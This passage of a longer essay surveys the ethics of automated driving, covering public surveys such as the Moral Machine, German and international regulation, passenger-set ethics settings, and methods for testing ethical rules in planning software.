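*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports the best-known attempt to find out what the public thinks, an online game launched in June 2016. In each scene, a car can't avoid an accident, and the user decides whether it stays on course and kills one group or swerves and kills the other. The scenes vary nine factors, such as the number of characters, their age and sex, whether they are passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians are crossing legally. Users in 233 countries and territories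 made 39.61 million decisions.

Users most strongly preferred saving people over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. The probability of sparing younger characters was 0.49 higher than that of sparing older ones. If one of the two groups always dies, the two probabilities add up to 1, so users spared the younger group about three times in four.

Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The Western cluster includes North America and much of Europe, the Eastern cluster includes countries such as Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and the Southern cluster includes Latin America, France and some places with French influence. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the Eastern cluster and stronger in the Southern one. The Southern cluster also had a stronger preference for sparing women and a weaker one for sparing people over pets. But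 the clusters hardly differed in how they weighed pedestrians against passengers, or people who obey traffic law against people who break it, which are choices a planner might really face.

A carmaker couldn't turn these answers into weights. The users were volunteers, probably younger and keener on technology than other people on the road. Every outcome in the game was certain, and the car always had exact information about who was in front of it. Hölzer notes that real cars can't reliably recognise age, gender or social status, and sometimes can't even count the people ahead. Jean-François Bonnefon, one of the game's creators, has explained that they included social status to show the limits of using such experiments for policy.

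### A button for treating people equally

The game had no option for treating both groups alike. Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, added one and concluded that people had seemed to favour unequal treatment because they were forced to choose. With the new option, the share who wanted to save people of higher social status fell from 79.7% to 12.7%, and 61.1% wanted cars to treat all ages equally. However, 53.1% still favoured people who obey the rules.

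The game's creators replied that the wording made equality attractive, as Cosmos' *How morally egalitarian are we?* describes. Treating children and elderly people equally sounds fair, but it could also mean that the car kills either without distinction. In Bigman and Gray's second study, which used less flattering wording, the share choosing equality fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half of the questions. The creators also released data from a page where users could set a slider for each of the nine factors, and many of the settings favoured one group over another. However, each slider's starting position reflected the user's earlier forced choices, which may have pulled the final settings towards inequality.

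Even the study's finding on saving more lives is disputed. In their book on regulating such dilemmas, Paulo and Kirchmair report that 81.6% of participants still preferred to save the larger group when they could choose equal treatment. According to Hölzer, the study's supplementary data show the reverse, with 81.6% choosing equal treatment and only 17.9% the larger group. If he is right, the book loses its main evidence that people still prefer to save the larger group when equal treatment is an option.

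The option of equal treatment is also ambiguous when the groups differ in size. Ignoring age is a clear way to treat a child and a pensioner equally. But with five people on one side and one on the other, equal treatment could mean ignoring the numbers or counting each person once, which favours the five.

### Can a survey justify a rule?

Armin Grunwald, who was a member of the German commission on the ethics of driverless cars, rejects using surveys to set these priorities. In Science Media Center's *Welcher Ethik sollten autonome Autos folgen?*, a collection of German experts' reactions to the Moral Machine, he argues that what most people want doesn't show what is right. A survey taken after any serious crime, he says, would almost certainly show a majority for the death penalty. Other critics whom Krügel cites add that surveys collect preferences without the arguments for them, and that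 few participants had any experience of driverless cars.

Paulo and Kirchmair accept that a majority can be wrong, so they propose judging a policy by how well it fits both public preferences and established moral theories, with human rights as the tie-breaker. On age, Moral Machine respondents favour the young, while Bigman and Gray's participants mostly favour equality. Moral theories also disagree, because a utilitarian may count the extra years of life a young person would lose, while a Kantian rejects any ranking of people. The human right to equal treatment then breaks the tie against using age.

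Hölzer likes this proposal but doubts that human rights add an independent reason, since the Kantian already objects to discrimination. Human rights may also permit several policies, which is a serious limit for a planner. They can rule out a weight for age but can't determine whether equality should have a weight of 0.1 or 0.5 in the Munich sum.

### Choosing a position in the lane

Most driving decisions are unlike those in the Moral Machine. Krügel and Matthias Uhl showed a representative sample of 1,807 people in Germany a driverless car between two other vehicles. Each participant could move the car left or right in 99 steps. Moving closer to one vehicle made a collision with it more likely, and the overall risk of a collision was lowest in the middle. Krügel and Uhl told participants to assume that a collision would kill everyone involved.

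On average, participants moved the car away from the vehicle with more people in it, accepting a higher chance of a collision to make the worst collision less likely. They did much the same when they imagined themselves inside the driverless car. In a follow-up, nearly all of those questioned knew that the middle was the safest place for them.

A simple model shows how small this sacrifice can be. Suppose a driverless car with one passenger has a car with five people on its left and a car with one person on its right. In the middle, it has the same small probability *p* of hitting either. Moving a distance *x* to the right multiplies the probability on that side by *e*<sup>*kx*</sup> and divides the other by the same amount, where *k* is a constant. The expected number of deaths is

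$$D(x) = 6p\,e^{-kx} + 2p\,e^{kx}$$

Expected deaths are lowest when *e*<sup>2*kx*</sup> = 3. They are 13% lower there than in the middle, but the passenger's own risk is 15% higher, so a risk of one in a million becomes 1.15 in a million. In a Moral Machine scene, a passenger who gives way to five pedestrians goes from certain survival to certain death. People are more generous when choosing a position in the lane, as one would expect when the added risk is so much smaller.

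Adding probabilities alone doesn't seem to change people's judgements much. In another of Krügel's studies, with 1,011 Americans, 92% would divert a runaway trolley from five people towards one. When the five had an 80% chance of escaping, 49% still would. The expected number of deaths is then the same on both tracks, since 5 × 0.2 = 1. People therefore split about evenly where a planner that minimizes expected deaths would rate the two options equally. The results were almost identical when Krügel replaced the trolley with a driverless car and the deaths with accident risks of 1% or less.

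The two kinds of survey differ more in their questions. Participants who care about both sides can choose a lane position that leaves each some room, whereas in a forced choice even a slight preference decides which group dies. The German survey also varied only the number of people, the type of vehicle and whether the participant was on board, so no one had to choose between a child and a pensioner.

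In *The global consensus on the risk management of autonomous driving*, Krügel and Uhl (2025) surveyed almost 11,000 people in eight culturally different countries and found strikingly similar preferences. In every country, the vast majority weighed the severity of an accident as well as its probability. This suggests that one rule for everyday risk could work in many countries, which is useful to regulators. But it doesn't show that the disagreements in the Moral Machine have gone away. Those were partly about age, sex and status, and might return if the people on either side of the lane differed in those ways.

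The surveys also help to set some of the Munich planner's weights more than others. In Germany, participants gave a cyclist slightly more room than a car with one occupant when a collision would have killed either person, but the difference was too small to be conclusive. In the eight-country study, cyclists received no extra consideration beyond that given for their greater vulnerability. This supports a planner that counts a cyclist's likely injuries accurately and adds no extra weight. Neither result helps to set the weight for responsibility. The Reasonable Crowd study, in which people compared whole drives, could help with more of the rules of ordinary driving, but its participants all had driving experience in North America.

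### What the law settles

A parliament can protect people whom a majority would put last, apply the same rule to every manufacturer and answer for it at the next election. In 2017, a government-appointed ethics commission in Germany published the first national ethical rules for automated driving. Rule 7 puts human life above animal life. Rule 9 forbids distinctions based on personal features such as age. It leaves open whether a car may sacrifice a few people to save many, but bars those who create the risks of mobility from sacrificing uninvolved people.

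Rule 9 conflicts with the preference of Moral Machine participants for sparing the young. Awad and colleagues warn that regulators will have to explain the rule and will face a strong backlash when a car sacrifices a child, but they don't conclude that the rule is wrong.

Germany's Act on Autonomous Driving followed in 2021. Section 1e of the Road Traffic Act now requires an accident-avoidance system that avoids and reduces harm. If the system can't avoid harming one of several legally protected interests, it must consider their importance and put human life first. If it can't avoid endangering human life, it may not weigh people by personal features. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* (Kirchmair, 2023) calls the result the "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

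In the toll example's terms, the Act puts life above property in a strict priority order and gives age zero weight. It doesn't rank five people against one, or passengers against pedestrians. Its last two requirements concern unavoidable harm, so they give little guidance on where in its lane a car should drive when no crash is imminent.

An old person is more likely than a young one to die from the same impact, so a planner that used age to estimate harm would leave older pedestrians more room. It's debatable whether the ban on personal features should apply to this use of age, since it protects people. A car can treat people unequally even if its planner gives no weight to age. Hölzer points out that sensors detect small children less easily than adults, and that a detection program may perform worse for groups that are rare in its training data. A ban on weights doesn't correct this, but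 separate tests for each group could reveal it.

International rules for approving vehicles come closer to settling the choice between hitting five people and hitting one. UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself but a person must take over on request. According to Hölzer, it lets the car swerve to avoid a crash only if swerving is at least as safe as braking, both for occupants and for other road users. The swerve must not force a vehicle in the next lane to brake harder than it can manage. It also must not cause a collision with anyone in the car's predicted path, so the car may not save five people by driving into a sixth.

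Hölzer concludes that braking should be the default in every crash scenario. A car that swerves can't predict how others will react, and if it leaves the road it may roll over or hit something its sensors missed. This is sensible advice for an emergency, but the car still needs priorities. Braking hard can shift risk to the people in the vehicle behind, and a car that has to pass between a truck and a cyclist must choose how much room to leave each, even if it slows down first.

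For ordinary driving, the UN regulation and the EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles both define "unreasonable" risk as an overall level of risk for occupants and other road users that is higher than with a competent and careful human driver. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) found in *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk in Current Automated Driving* that neither text defines risk or safety.

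A driverless car can lower the total risk on the road while raising it for some people. Suppose a careful human driver would create a risk of 5 for the car's occupants and 5 for cyclists and pedestrians, while a driverless car would create risks of 2 and 7. The total falls from 10 to 9, but cyclists and pedestrians face 40% more risk. Koopman and Widen therefore argue that, however few crashes a driverless car has in total, it is acceptably safe only if it also avoids shifting risk onto vulnerable groups and does not drive negligently.

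In its 2020 report on the ethics of connected and automated vehicles, the European Commission's expert group recommended that cars adapt their behaviour around vulnerable road users, and that their conduct in dilemmas follow from a continuous distribution of risk that aims at both safety and equality. These recommendations are not binding, and whether risks are equal depends on the unit used to measure them. If a cyclist at 15 km/h and a car passenger at 45 km/h face the same risk per kilometre, the cyclist faces a third of the passenger's risk per hour.

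The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves the details to a statement of safety principles that the government must write. The principles must aim for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and for safer roads in Great Britain overall. The government asked for evidence on the principles in June 2025 and planned to bring the whole scheme into effect in the second half of 2027. It does not appear to have issued the final statement yet. The Act sets a minimum for total safety but does not specify how risk should be distributed, so a limit on shifting risk to cyclists and pedestrians would fit naturally in the statement.

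| Choice | What the texts settle |
|---|---|
| A person or property | Human life comes first (German Act) |
| A child or an adult | No weighting by age (German Act) |
| Five people or one | Open in the German Act; no swerving into others under UN Regulation 157 |
| Passenger or pedestrian | Open in the German Act; the Ethics Commission protects people who are not involved |
| Cyclist's or passenger's risk in ordinary traffic | More equal protection (EU expert group), but no number |
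| Risk or travel time | No more overall risk than with a careful human driver (UN and EU); nothing on how much time a further reduction is worth |

Sütfeld, Bronson and Kirchmair doubt that texts like these guide a car at all. In the paper behind *Automated Vehicle Regulation Needs to Speak to Code, not to Humans*, a 2025 seminar at the Swedish traffic safety research centre SAFER, they argue that European and German rules are written for human readers and do not account for uncertainty in a car's perception and predictions. Engineers have to translate phrases such as "reduce harm", which are so ambiguous that very different translations would comply, into numbers. On this view, a manufacturer that follows the law still sets most of the weights itself.

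### A knob for the passenger

Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) propose letting the passenger set the car's priorities. In *The Ethical Knob*, they imagine a control with settings that range from altruistic, which favours other people, through impartial, to egoistic, which favours the passengers. The manufacturer would only have to ensure that the car follows the setting.

One argument for letting passengers choose the car's ethical setting is that human drivers already decide how much risk to take for others. People who disagree about such questions would also not have to live by one company's answer. Responsibility would be clearer too, because a passenger who chose the egoistic setting could hardly blame the programmer for what the car did.

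Gogoll and Müller (2017) replied, in *Autonomous Cars: In Favor of a Mandatory Ethics Setting*, that free choice would probably leave everyone worse off. Their argument relies on the prisoner's dilemma, a situation in which each person does better by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does. Suppose the egoistic setting lowers the owner's risk by 1 unit, and that living among egoistic cars raises everybody's risk by 3. These invented figures are one owner's total risk:

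| | Other cars impartial | Other cars egoistic |
|---|---|---|
| Own car impartial | 6 | 9 |
| Own car egoistic | 5 | 8 |

Whatever the others do, the owner is 1 unit safer with the egoistic setting. If everyone chooses it, each has a risk of 8 instead of 6. A law imposing a non-egoistic setting on all cars would bring the risk back to 6, so even a selfish owner has a reason to vote for it.

The argument works only if the egoistic setting adds more harm to other people than it spares the owner. The few accidents in the Munich simulations fit this pattern. Compared with the ethical planner, the selfish one increased harm to other road users by more than it reduced harm to its own car.

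It also assumes that people would choose the egoistic setting. The best-known evidence for this is a set of six online surveys by Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2016), which Krügel summarises. Participants considered a car that could either swerve, killing the one or two people on board, or drive on into between 1 and 100 pedestrians. The more pedestrians the car could save, the more participants approved of sacrificing the passengers, even when they pictured themselves or a relative in the car. They wanted other people to buy cars that would make this sacrifice, but preferred to ride in one that would always protect them.

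Krügel and Uhl found no such conflict in any of their eight countries when the question was about everyday risk. If this holds for real purchases, most buyers would lose nothing they value under a common setting, and the case for a knob would also be weaker, because few people would want to turn it. But moving a car on a screen had no consequences for the participants. A buyer choosing between two real cars may be less generous if the dealer advertises one as safer for the family.

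A more basic objection is that the owner's choice affects people outside the car. In the table, every owner gains something from the egoistic setting and loses when others use it, but a child walking to school only loses and has no knob to set. The Ethics Commission's principle about people who are not involved supports this objection, since it suggests that whoever brings a dangerous machine onto the road should not decide how much of the danger others bear.

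Driverless taxis make the idea even less practical, because a passenger who books a ten-minute ride doesn't own the car and may share it with strangers who would choose a different setting. Passengers could still make choices that hardly affect anyone else, such as gentler braking or a slower route, within limits that keep the risk to others below a fixed level. Grandi and colleagues similarly let urgency change their hospital robot's ranking, but never let it put speed above safety.

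### What the maker decides

Even if parliament and the public have stated their priorities, someone at the company has to turn them into numerical weights. The company knows best what its sensors can detect and how quickly its cars can stop, and a weight that seems fair can produce dangerous driving if it ignores these limits. Krügel describes a widespread view among engineers that dilemmas are rare or implausible and that the right response is to avoid collisions in the first place. On this view, a car that drives lawfully and carefully needs no separate ethical priorities.

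Evans, de Moura and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Driving Without Ethics*, defend part of this view. They argue that a machine doesn't understand values and can't make moral decisions, though its behaviour can still wrong people. Their example is a coffee machine that chooses whom to serve and ends up serving young men but never old women. The machine has no concept of age or gender, but its designers must still prevent this discrimination. In normal driving, they argue, a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety at once, for instance by leaving cyclists more space, so ordinary good design is enough.

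Despite their paper's title, Evans and colleagues don't extend this to unavoidable collisions or to risky manoeuvres that set a passenger's safety against someone else's. In those cases the car needs a rule for weighing competing claims, and they want the rule to match what the people affected expect. One possible rule they mention always puts child pedestrians before passengers, and another favours the most vulnerable person in a crash. A manufacturer that adopted the first rule in Germany would probably break the ban on weighing people by age.

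Whether a car can satisfy everyone's claim to safety in normal driving depends on what counts as satisfying it. If it means keeping each person's risk below some limit, a careful car can often do this, but somebody must choose the limit. Even when everyone's risk is below the limit, the car still has to choose between positions slightly safer for a cyclist and positions slightly safer for its passenger. Traffic law may set a minimum passing distance, but it doesn't determine how the car should use the remaining space.

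Krügel describes patents issued to Google and its sister company Waymo between 2014 and 2019 in which a car compares manoeuvres by their total risk. The calculation includes risks to other people and can give more weight to pedestrians. Another Google patent, from 2014, covers where the car drives within its lane. The car could move away from a truck for its own safety, even if that brings it closer to a small car on the other side, or it could leave more room for cyclists. The patents leave open how much each harm should count and who decides, and a company may never use what it has patented.

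Companies mostly publish results. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026), a review of technical failures, ethics and policy, reports that Waymo's data suggest much lower rates of injury and property damage than human driving. Figures for each type of road user are more useful because they could show whether risk has shifted from one group to another. In a 2025 study, Waymo's researchers reported that over 56.7 million miles without a human driver, its cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 82% fewer that injured cyclists than the human benchmark.

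If these figures are right, Waymo has avoided the outcome that Koopman and Widen worry about most, in which passengers gain safety at the expense of pedestrians and cyclists. The figures don't show how the cars trade one person's risk against another's, or against time. For example, a company that cut injuries to cyclists by 82% might have cut them by 90% if it had let each trip take a minute longer. Neither Waymo nor its competitors appear to have published the weights their cars give to each person's risk and to time.

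An accident in San Francisco shows why outsiders might want to know more about a driverless car's priorities. In October 2023, a driverless taxi from Cruise, owned by General Motors, ran over a pedestrian and then drove on to the side of the road, dragging her several metres. Clearing the road after a minor collision is usually sensible, but here it further injured the pedestrian under the car. The international Convention on Road Traffic obliges human drivers to stop after an accident, but a 2020 proposal would have exempted automated vehicles from this duty. Following the law is a weaker safeguard if the law leaves out a duty expected of human drivers.

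Krügel and two colleagues surveyed 1,138 Americans about this question two years before the accident. Participants strongly preferred cars that stop after a collision, call the police and record what happened, and said they would pay for the technology. Most believed that driverless cars could already do this. The companies knew that the cars couldn't, but the public didn't know about this priority and so had no reason to object to it.

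Publishing the weights might not help much, because a weight's effect depends on the rest of the software and may differ between planners. It would be more informative to publish what the car does in a fixed set of ordinary scenes, such as how far it stays from a cyclist when a truck is on its other side, how long it waits behind a scooter, and how much closer it passes when it is running late. A regulator could run the same scenes on every company's software without seeing any code, and cyclists could judge the distances for themselves.

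## Comparing plans with and without ethical rules

A published test of how much room a car leaves a cyclist would show outsiders how the car drives, but not whether an ethical rule is the reason. To find out, a tester needs a paired comparison, which runs the same planner on the same problem with and without the rule. Principles2Plan's side-by-side display is a simple version of this comparison, but working out what each rule contributes takes more runs.

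### Running the comparison

In the gas leak example, a rescue robot either searches for a trapped person first (plan A, six steps) or shuts the gas valve first (plan B, nine steps). Suppose the user rates both exposing the neighbours and delaying the rescue at 4, and each point adds a penalty of 10.

The tester changes only the ethical rules and keeps everything else the same, including the problem files, the planner's version and its search settings. The tester first removes all the rules, then restores them one at a time.

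| Rules switched on | Plan A | Plan B | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 9 | A |
| Exposure only | 46 | 9 | B |
| Delay only | 6 | 49 | A |
| Both | 46 | 49 | A |

The exposure rule changes the plan and the delay rule changes it back, so comparing only "none" with "both" would hide these effects. The delay rule has no visible effect by itself because the robot searches first even without any rules. The tester should therefore try each rule alone and also leave each rule out of the full set in turn. For ten rules, this takes 22 runs, including one with no rules and one with all ten, whereas trying every combination would take 1,024.

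The tester then varies each weight until the plan changes. Turning off the delay rule lowers the threshold for the exposure rating from 4.3 to 0.3, so any rating from 1 to 5 sends the robot to the valve. A threshold therefore means little unless the tester also reports the other settings. If the planner always finds the optimal plan, raising a penalty never leads it to a plan with more of the penalized feature, so the tester can find a threshold by repeatedly halving the range. Ten halvings narrow a range of 0 to 100 to a width of about 0.1. However, a range can contain several thresholds if there are more than two candidate plans.

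Finally, the tester records what each change improved and what it made worse. The totals in the table are unsuitable for this, because plan B totals 9 in one row and 49 in another although the robot does the same thing. Better measures are the number of steps, the minutes until the robot reaches the trapped person and the minutes during which the neighbours breathe gas. The Munich team's test likewise compared three driving planners by risk and harm rather than by the sums they minimized.

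### What can mislead

When two plans score the same, the planner's choice between them may be arbitrary. *Understanding a Robot's Guiding Ethical Principles via Automatically Generated Explanations* (Krarup, Lindner and colleagues, 2022) uses the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and someone can pull a lever to divert it towards one. In the paper's model, pulling the lever and refraining each take one action, so they score the same and a planner without ethical rules may return either. Adding a rule against causing harm then seems to reverse the decision if the planner happened to return "pull", but seems to do nothing if it happened to return "refrain". A tester can detect such ties by forbidding the returned plan and checking whether the next one scores the same.

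A wrong model of the world is harder to notice, because both runs use it. If the problem file wrongly records the gas valve as closed, the robot searches first whether or not the exposure rule is included, so the rule looks unnecessary. Only checking the file against the real building would reveal the mistake.

A rule can also pass every test because its conditions never hold. If every test building stands alone, a rule that protects neighbours can't change any plan. The tester should count the cases in which each rule applied, and report that a rule had no effect only if it applied in at least one case.

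The choice of test cases also matters, especially when the designer makes it. In *CARE-Drive*, Suryana, Bierenga and colleagues (2026) tested whether human reasons such as safety, fairness and obeying the law change the driving decisions of a vision-language model, an AI model that takes in images and text. In their scene, a car is stuck behind a cyclist on a road where the markings forbid overtaking, but most experts recommend overtaking anyway. The researchers ran each setting 30 times, with and without the reasons in the instructions, to reduce the effect of chance. They report that the reasons moved the model's decisions significantly towards the experts' advice.

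Before that, however, they had picked the model and the style of instruction that matched the experts most often in the basic version of the scene, with the reasons included, so the agreement in that version is partly due to the selection. Their later tests varied the time before an oncoming car would arrive, whether a vehicle was waiting behind and how long the car had followed the cyclist. These tests are better evidence, and in them the model responded to some factors more than others. It would help if someone other than the designer chose a few of the cases and withheld them until the settings were final.

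### The price of morality

Svegliato, Nashed and Zilberstein (2021), in *Ethically Compliant Sequential Decision Making*, built the paired comparison into the planner's design by keeping the task and the moral principle apart. The task is a Markov decision process, a model that lists the possible situations, the actions, the probability that an action leads from one situation to another, and a reward for each step. Because the outcomes are uncertain, the solution is not a fixed sequence of actions but a policy, which assigns an action to every situation. The moral principle only accepts or rejects whole policies. The planner solves

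$$\max_{\pi} V^{\pi} \quad \text{subject to } \rho(\pi)$$

where *V*<sup>π</sup> is the total reward that policy *π* can expect, and *ρ*(*π*) is true if the policy satisfies the principle. The alternative would be to subtract moral penalties from the reward. Svegliato and colleagues object that a small change to the reward can change behaviour in unforeseen ways, and that it forces travel time and morality into one unit.

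To remove the ethics from this planner, a tester deletes the constraint and solves the problem again. The resulting loss is the price of morality:

$$\psi = \lVert V^{\pi^*_\rho} - V^{\pi^*} \rVert_\infty = \max_{s} \left| V^{\pi^*_\rho}(s) - V^{\pi^*}(s) \right|$$

Here *π*\*<sub>ρ</sub> is the best policy that satisfies the principle, *π*\* is the best policy without it, and *s* is a situation. The formula gives the largest loss, so if a rule adds ten seconds to trips from 49 starting points and five minutes to trips from one, the result is five minutes. A designer interested in ordinary trips would want the average as well. If no policy satisfies the principle, the loss can't be calculated, and Svegliato and colleagues think the developer should reconsider the system.

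They tried this with a simulated car in a small city, where the speed limits are 25, 45 and 75 miles per hour. On each road the car can drive at the limit, or 10 miles per hour above or below it, and there is a 20% chance of many pedestrians. The moral principles are simplified versions of three ethical theories. Divine command theory becomes a list of forbidden situations. Ross's prima facie duties, which the Andersons also used, become penalties for careless and for needlessly slow driving, with a limit on the expected total. Virtue ethics becomes a set of exemplary drives that the car has to imitate. These are the prices on three trips, as percentages of the value of the policy without ethics:

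| Principle | Trip 1 | Trip 2 | Trip 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden: speeding | 14.55 | 15.33 | 20.12 |
| Forbidden: speeding, and driving at the limit among many pedestrians | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
| Duties, tolerance 3 | 16.07 | 16.52 | 24.30 |
| Duties, tolerance 6 | 11.96 | 11.80 | 21.37 |
| Duties, tolerance 9 | 7.91 | 7.15 | 18.87 |
| Examples: cautious driving | 21.13 | 22.35 | 27.92 |
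| Examples: cautious driving that also avoids highways and crowded places | 40.89 | 94.43 | 30.28 |

These increases in travel time look large mainly because the car without ethical rules speeds all the way. Driving at 75 instead of 85 miles per hour takes 13% longer, so most of the increase in the first row comes from obeying the speed limit. Slowing down among pedestrians adds only about 6% to the travel time of a law-abiding car. Because the increase depends on how badly the comparison car behaves, a useful baseline would be a car that someone might put on the road.

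The table has identical rows for a car that avoids the longer list of forbidden situations and a car that copies a cautious driver. Both drive at the speed limit when there are few pedestrians and below it when there are many. The comparison measures behaviour, so it can't be used to tell which theory a car follows.

The price also leaves out any benefit to people. Avoiding highways and crowded places nearly doubles the cost of the second trip. That might be worthwhile if it kept the car away from hundreds of schoolchildren and absurd if the school was closed, but the price would be 94% in both cases.

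The tolerance for neglected duties lets the car speed on the first road of its trip with a certain probability, so the same policy can produce different drives. A fair test therefore has to compare averages over many runs with and without the principle.

*SCALES* (2022) trains decision-making software under a limit on unfairness and varies that limit step by step. The expected return falls as the limit tightens, and the best policy is as unfair as the limit allows. A designer should therefore treat the limit as the amount of unfairness the software will probably produce, not as a safety margin.

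### Seven experts and two methods

Svegliato and colleagues also asked seven experts in planning and robotics, none with experience in ethics, to program moral requirements in two ways. Under these requirements, the car could speed among few pedestrians, or drive at the limit among many, at most once per trip on average, and it could never speed among many. In one task the experts changed the rewards, and in the other they defined duties, penalties and a tolerance. The order of the tasks was random.

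With duties, every expert produced a policy that met the requirements, made full use of the one permitted violation and was as fast as the requirements allowed. With rewards, most experts produced cars that were either faster but broke the rules too often, or slower than necessary. The experts took 24 minutes on average with duties and 45 with rewards.

Seven people is a small group, but the difference in accuracy is hardly surprising, because a tolerance directly expresses a requirement like "at most once on average". Suppose a trip has two similar roads, and speeding on either saves 20 seconds. The car speeds on both if the penalty is below 20 and on neither if it is above 20, so no penalty reliably produces one violation. A penalty would have directly expressed a requirement to speed only when it saves at least 20 seconds. The study is good evidence that the form of a rule should match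 the requirement, and weaker evidence that constraints are easier to use in general.

### Several moral theories at once

When there is only one ethical principle, the comparison is between a plan made with it and a plan made without it. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (Kolker, Fraga Pereira and colleagues, 2025) lets a planner follow several moral theories, which the designers can rank or leave tied. In its example, Hal, a diabetic who has lost his insulin, can wait 200 minutes for a delivery or take some from the house of his neighbour Carla, who may need it herself. Without insulin, Hal has a 60% chance of dying in every ten minutes and Carla has a 10% chance.

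The planner looks back from every possible outcome. A theory objects to a policy after an outcome if another policy could have led to a better one and was also the better choice in advance. If a higher-ranked theory prefers the policy, the objection doesn't count. The policy's "non-acceptability" is

$$N(\pi) = \sum_{h} P(h) \times (\text{number of objections after } h)$$

where *P*(*h*) is the probability of the course of events *h*. The planner chooses the policy with the lowest value.

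| Theories and their ranking | Hal's wellbeing | Carla's wellbeing | Plan | Non-acceptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hal's and Carla's interests tied | −8.93 | −1.10 | Take insulin | 0.109 |
| Hal first | −8.93 | −1.10 | Take insulin | 0 |
| Carla first | −10.21 | 0 | Wait | 0 |
| Hal, Carla and a ban on stealing tied | −8.93 | −1.10 | Take insulin | 0.237 |
| Hal tied with a ban on stealing without compensation, Carla below | −8.93 | −1.10 | Take insulin, leave the most money | 0.147 |

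When Carla's interests move from a tie to first place, Hal loses 1.28 and Carla gains 1.10. These effects can no longer be summarized in one figure without deciding how to combine them, and the theories disagree about how to do that.

Comparing only the plans can also hide a rule's effect. When stealing is banned, Hal still takes the insulin, so the plan is the same as without the ban. But non-acceptability more than doubles, because he now breaks a rule that one of the theories treats as absolute.

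The table also includes a comparison that changes two things at once. Non-acceptability falls from 0.237 to 0.147 once compensation counts, which Kolker and colleagues describe as a partial recovery. But Carla's interests are tied with Hal's in one of these rows and rank below his in the other, so the improvement may have little to do with compensation. Compensation does seem to have changed the plan. Without it, leaving Carla a lot of money and leaving her a little were tied, and with it Hal leaves as much as he can.

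This planner always returns the least objectionable plan available, whereas the one by Svegliato and colleagues returns nothing if it can't satisfy its principle. Always having a plan makes comparisons possible in more cases, but that plan may be objectionable under every theory, so testers should report its non-acceptability too. The method suits small problems because the computation can grow exponentially with the length of the plan. The insulin example has only 286 combinations of situation and time.

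### Questioning a single plan

Lindner and colleagues define when a plan is permissible under a stated principle, which lets someone check whether a finished plan is acceptable. The conflict checks for SLEEC rules don't do this, because they compare rules with one another. Lindner and colleagues apply their definitions to the trolley problem and to a variant in which the only way to save five people is to push a large man off a footbridge into the trolley's path.

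| Principle | Pull the lever | Push the man |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing that is bad in itself | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Bring about the best reachable result | Permitted | Permitted |
| Cause no harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Cause no harm and prevent all avoidable harm | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Don't use harm as a means to the goal | Permitted | Forbidden |
| Double effect | Permitted | Forbidden |

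The principle of double effect permits a plan only if no action in it is bad in itself, its goal includes something good and nothing bad, any harm is only a side effect, and the good outweighs the bad. Pushing the man violates the first condition because pushing is bad in itself, and the third because his death is the means of stopping the trolley.

To decide whether a plan causes a harm, the software skips actions and checks whether the harm disappears. It has to try skipping combinations of actions as well as single ones. If a robot has opened two gas valves, for example, the leak stops only when the software skips both actions. A plan with nine steps has 512 such combinations, and one with 30 has more than a billion. Checking for actions that are bad in themselves takes only one pass through the plan. Checking that a plan reaches the best possible result can be as hard as planning itself,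 because the software has to rule out that any other plan has a better result.

Doing nothing always passes the test of causing no harm, so a rescue robot that stays in its van passes even if everyone in the building dies. The stricter principle, which Lindner and colleagues base on Isaac Asimov's first law of robotics, rules out such inaction when the robot could have saved someone. But it leaves no permissible option in either trolley case, because under every option somebody dies whom a different choice would have saved.

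The same checks give odd results for the car at the toll barrier. The fine and the lie both have negative values, so the principle of causing no harm forbids both, and only the side road passes. The best-result principle permits only the lie, which has the highest total. A permissibility check doesn't account for how bad a harm is unless the principle involves a sum, and it can't rank two plans that both pass.

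Krarup and colleagues let a user ask for another plan by naming a principle and asking why the robot did one thing rather than another. The software adds the alternative action and the principle as constraints and plans again. If no plan satisfies both, it drops the principle, produces the plan the user asked about and explains why the principle forbids it. In their example, a railway worker asks why the robot advised against pulling the lever. Under the principle of causing no harm, the answer is that pulling it would cause one death, while the robot would not have caused the five deaths that result from not pulling it. The worker can then ask again under the best-result principle, which permits pulling the lever.

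To keep the search simple, Krarup and colleagues count a harm as caused if it exists at the end and an action in the plan produced it. This can give a different result from the test of skipping actions. If gas is already leaking and the robot performs an action that would also have started a leak, the robot caused the harm under their definition but not under that of Lindner and colleagues, because the gas would have leaked anyway. A user who gets the answer "forbidden" needs to know which definition the software used.

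They tested the explanations online with 300 people and analysed 245 responses, excluding people who answered too fast or too slowly. Participants read the robot's judgement about the lever, with an explanation based on one of three principles, then predicted its judgement about the footbridge. Those who read the best-result explanation were more likely than the others to expect the robot to approve of pushing the man. Participants had therefore learned something about the principle and applied it to a new case.

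Some participants had also read about the alternative action, but this made no significant difference. With only two options, most people can probably work out the comparison themselves. An explicit comparison might help more with a twenty-step rescue plan, which has far more alternatives, but the study didn't include such a plan.

### When there is no weight to read

Driving software that learns from data may contain millions of numbers, none of which represents a cyclist's safety or a second of delay. A tester can't switch off a rule in such a system but can still change the scene and compare what the car does.

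Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems*, do this with a technique from software testing called metamorphic testing, which checks how two results should relate when nobody can specify the right answer for either. They chose four principles: treat people equally, put humans before animals, minimize casualties, and favour people who obey traffic rules. For equal treatment, the relation is

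$$r(s_1) = r(s_2) \ \text{and}\ p(s_1) \neq p(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; \pi(s_1) = \pi(s_2)$$

where *s*₁ and *s*₂ are scenes, *r* stands for features such as speed, *p* for personal features such as age or gender, and *π* for how the car drives. If only a pedestrian's age changes, the driving should stay the same.

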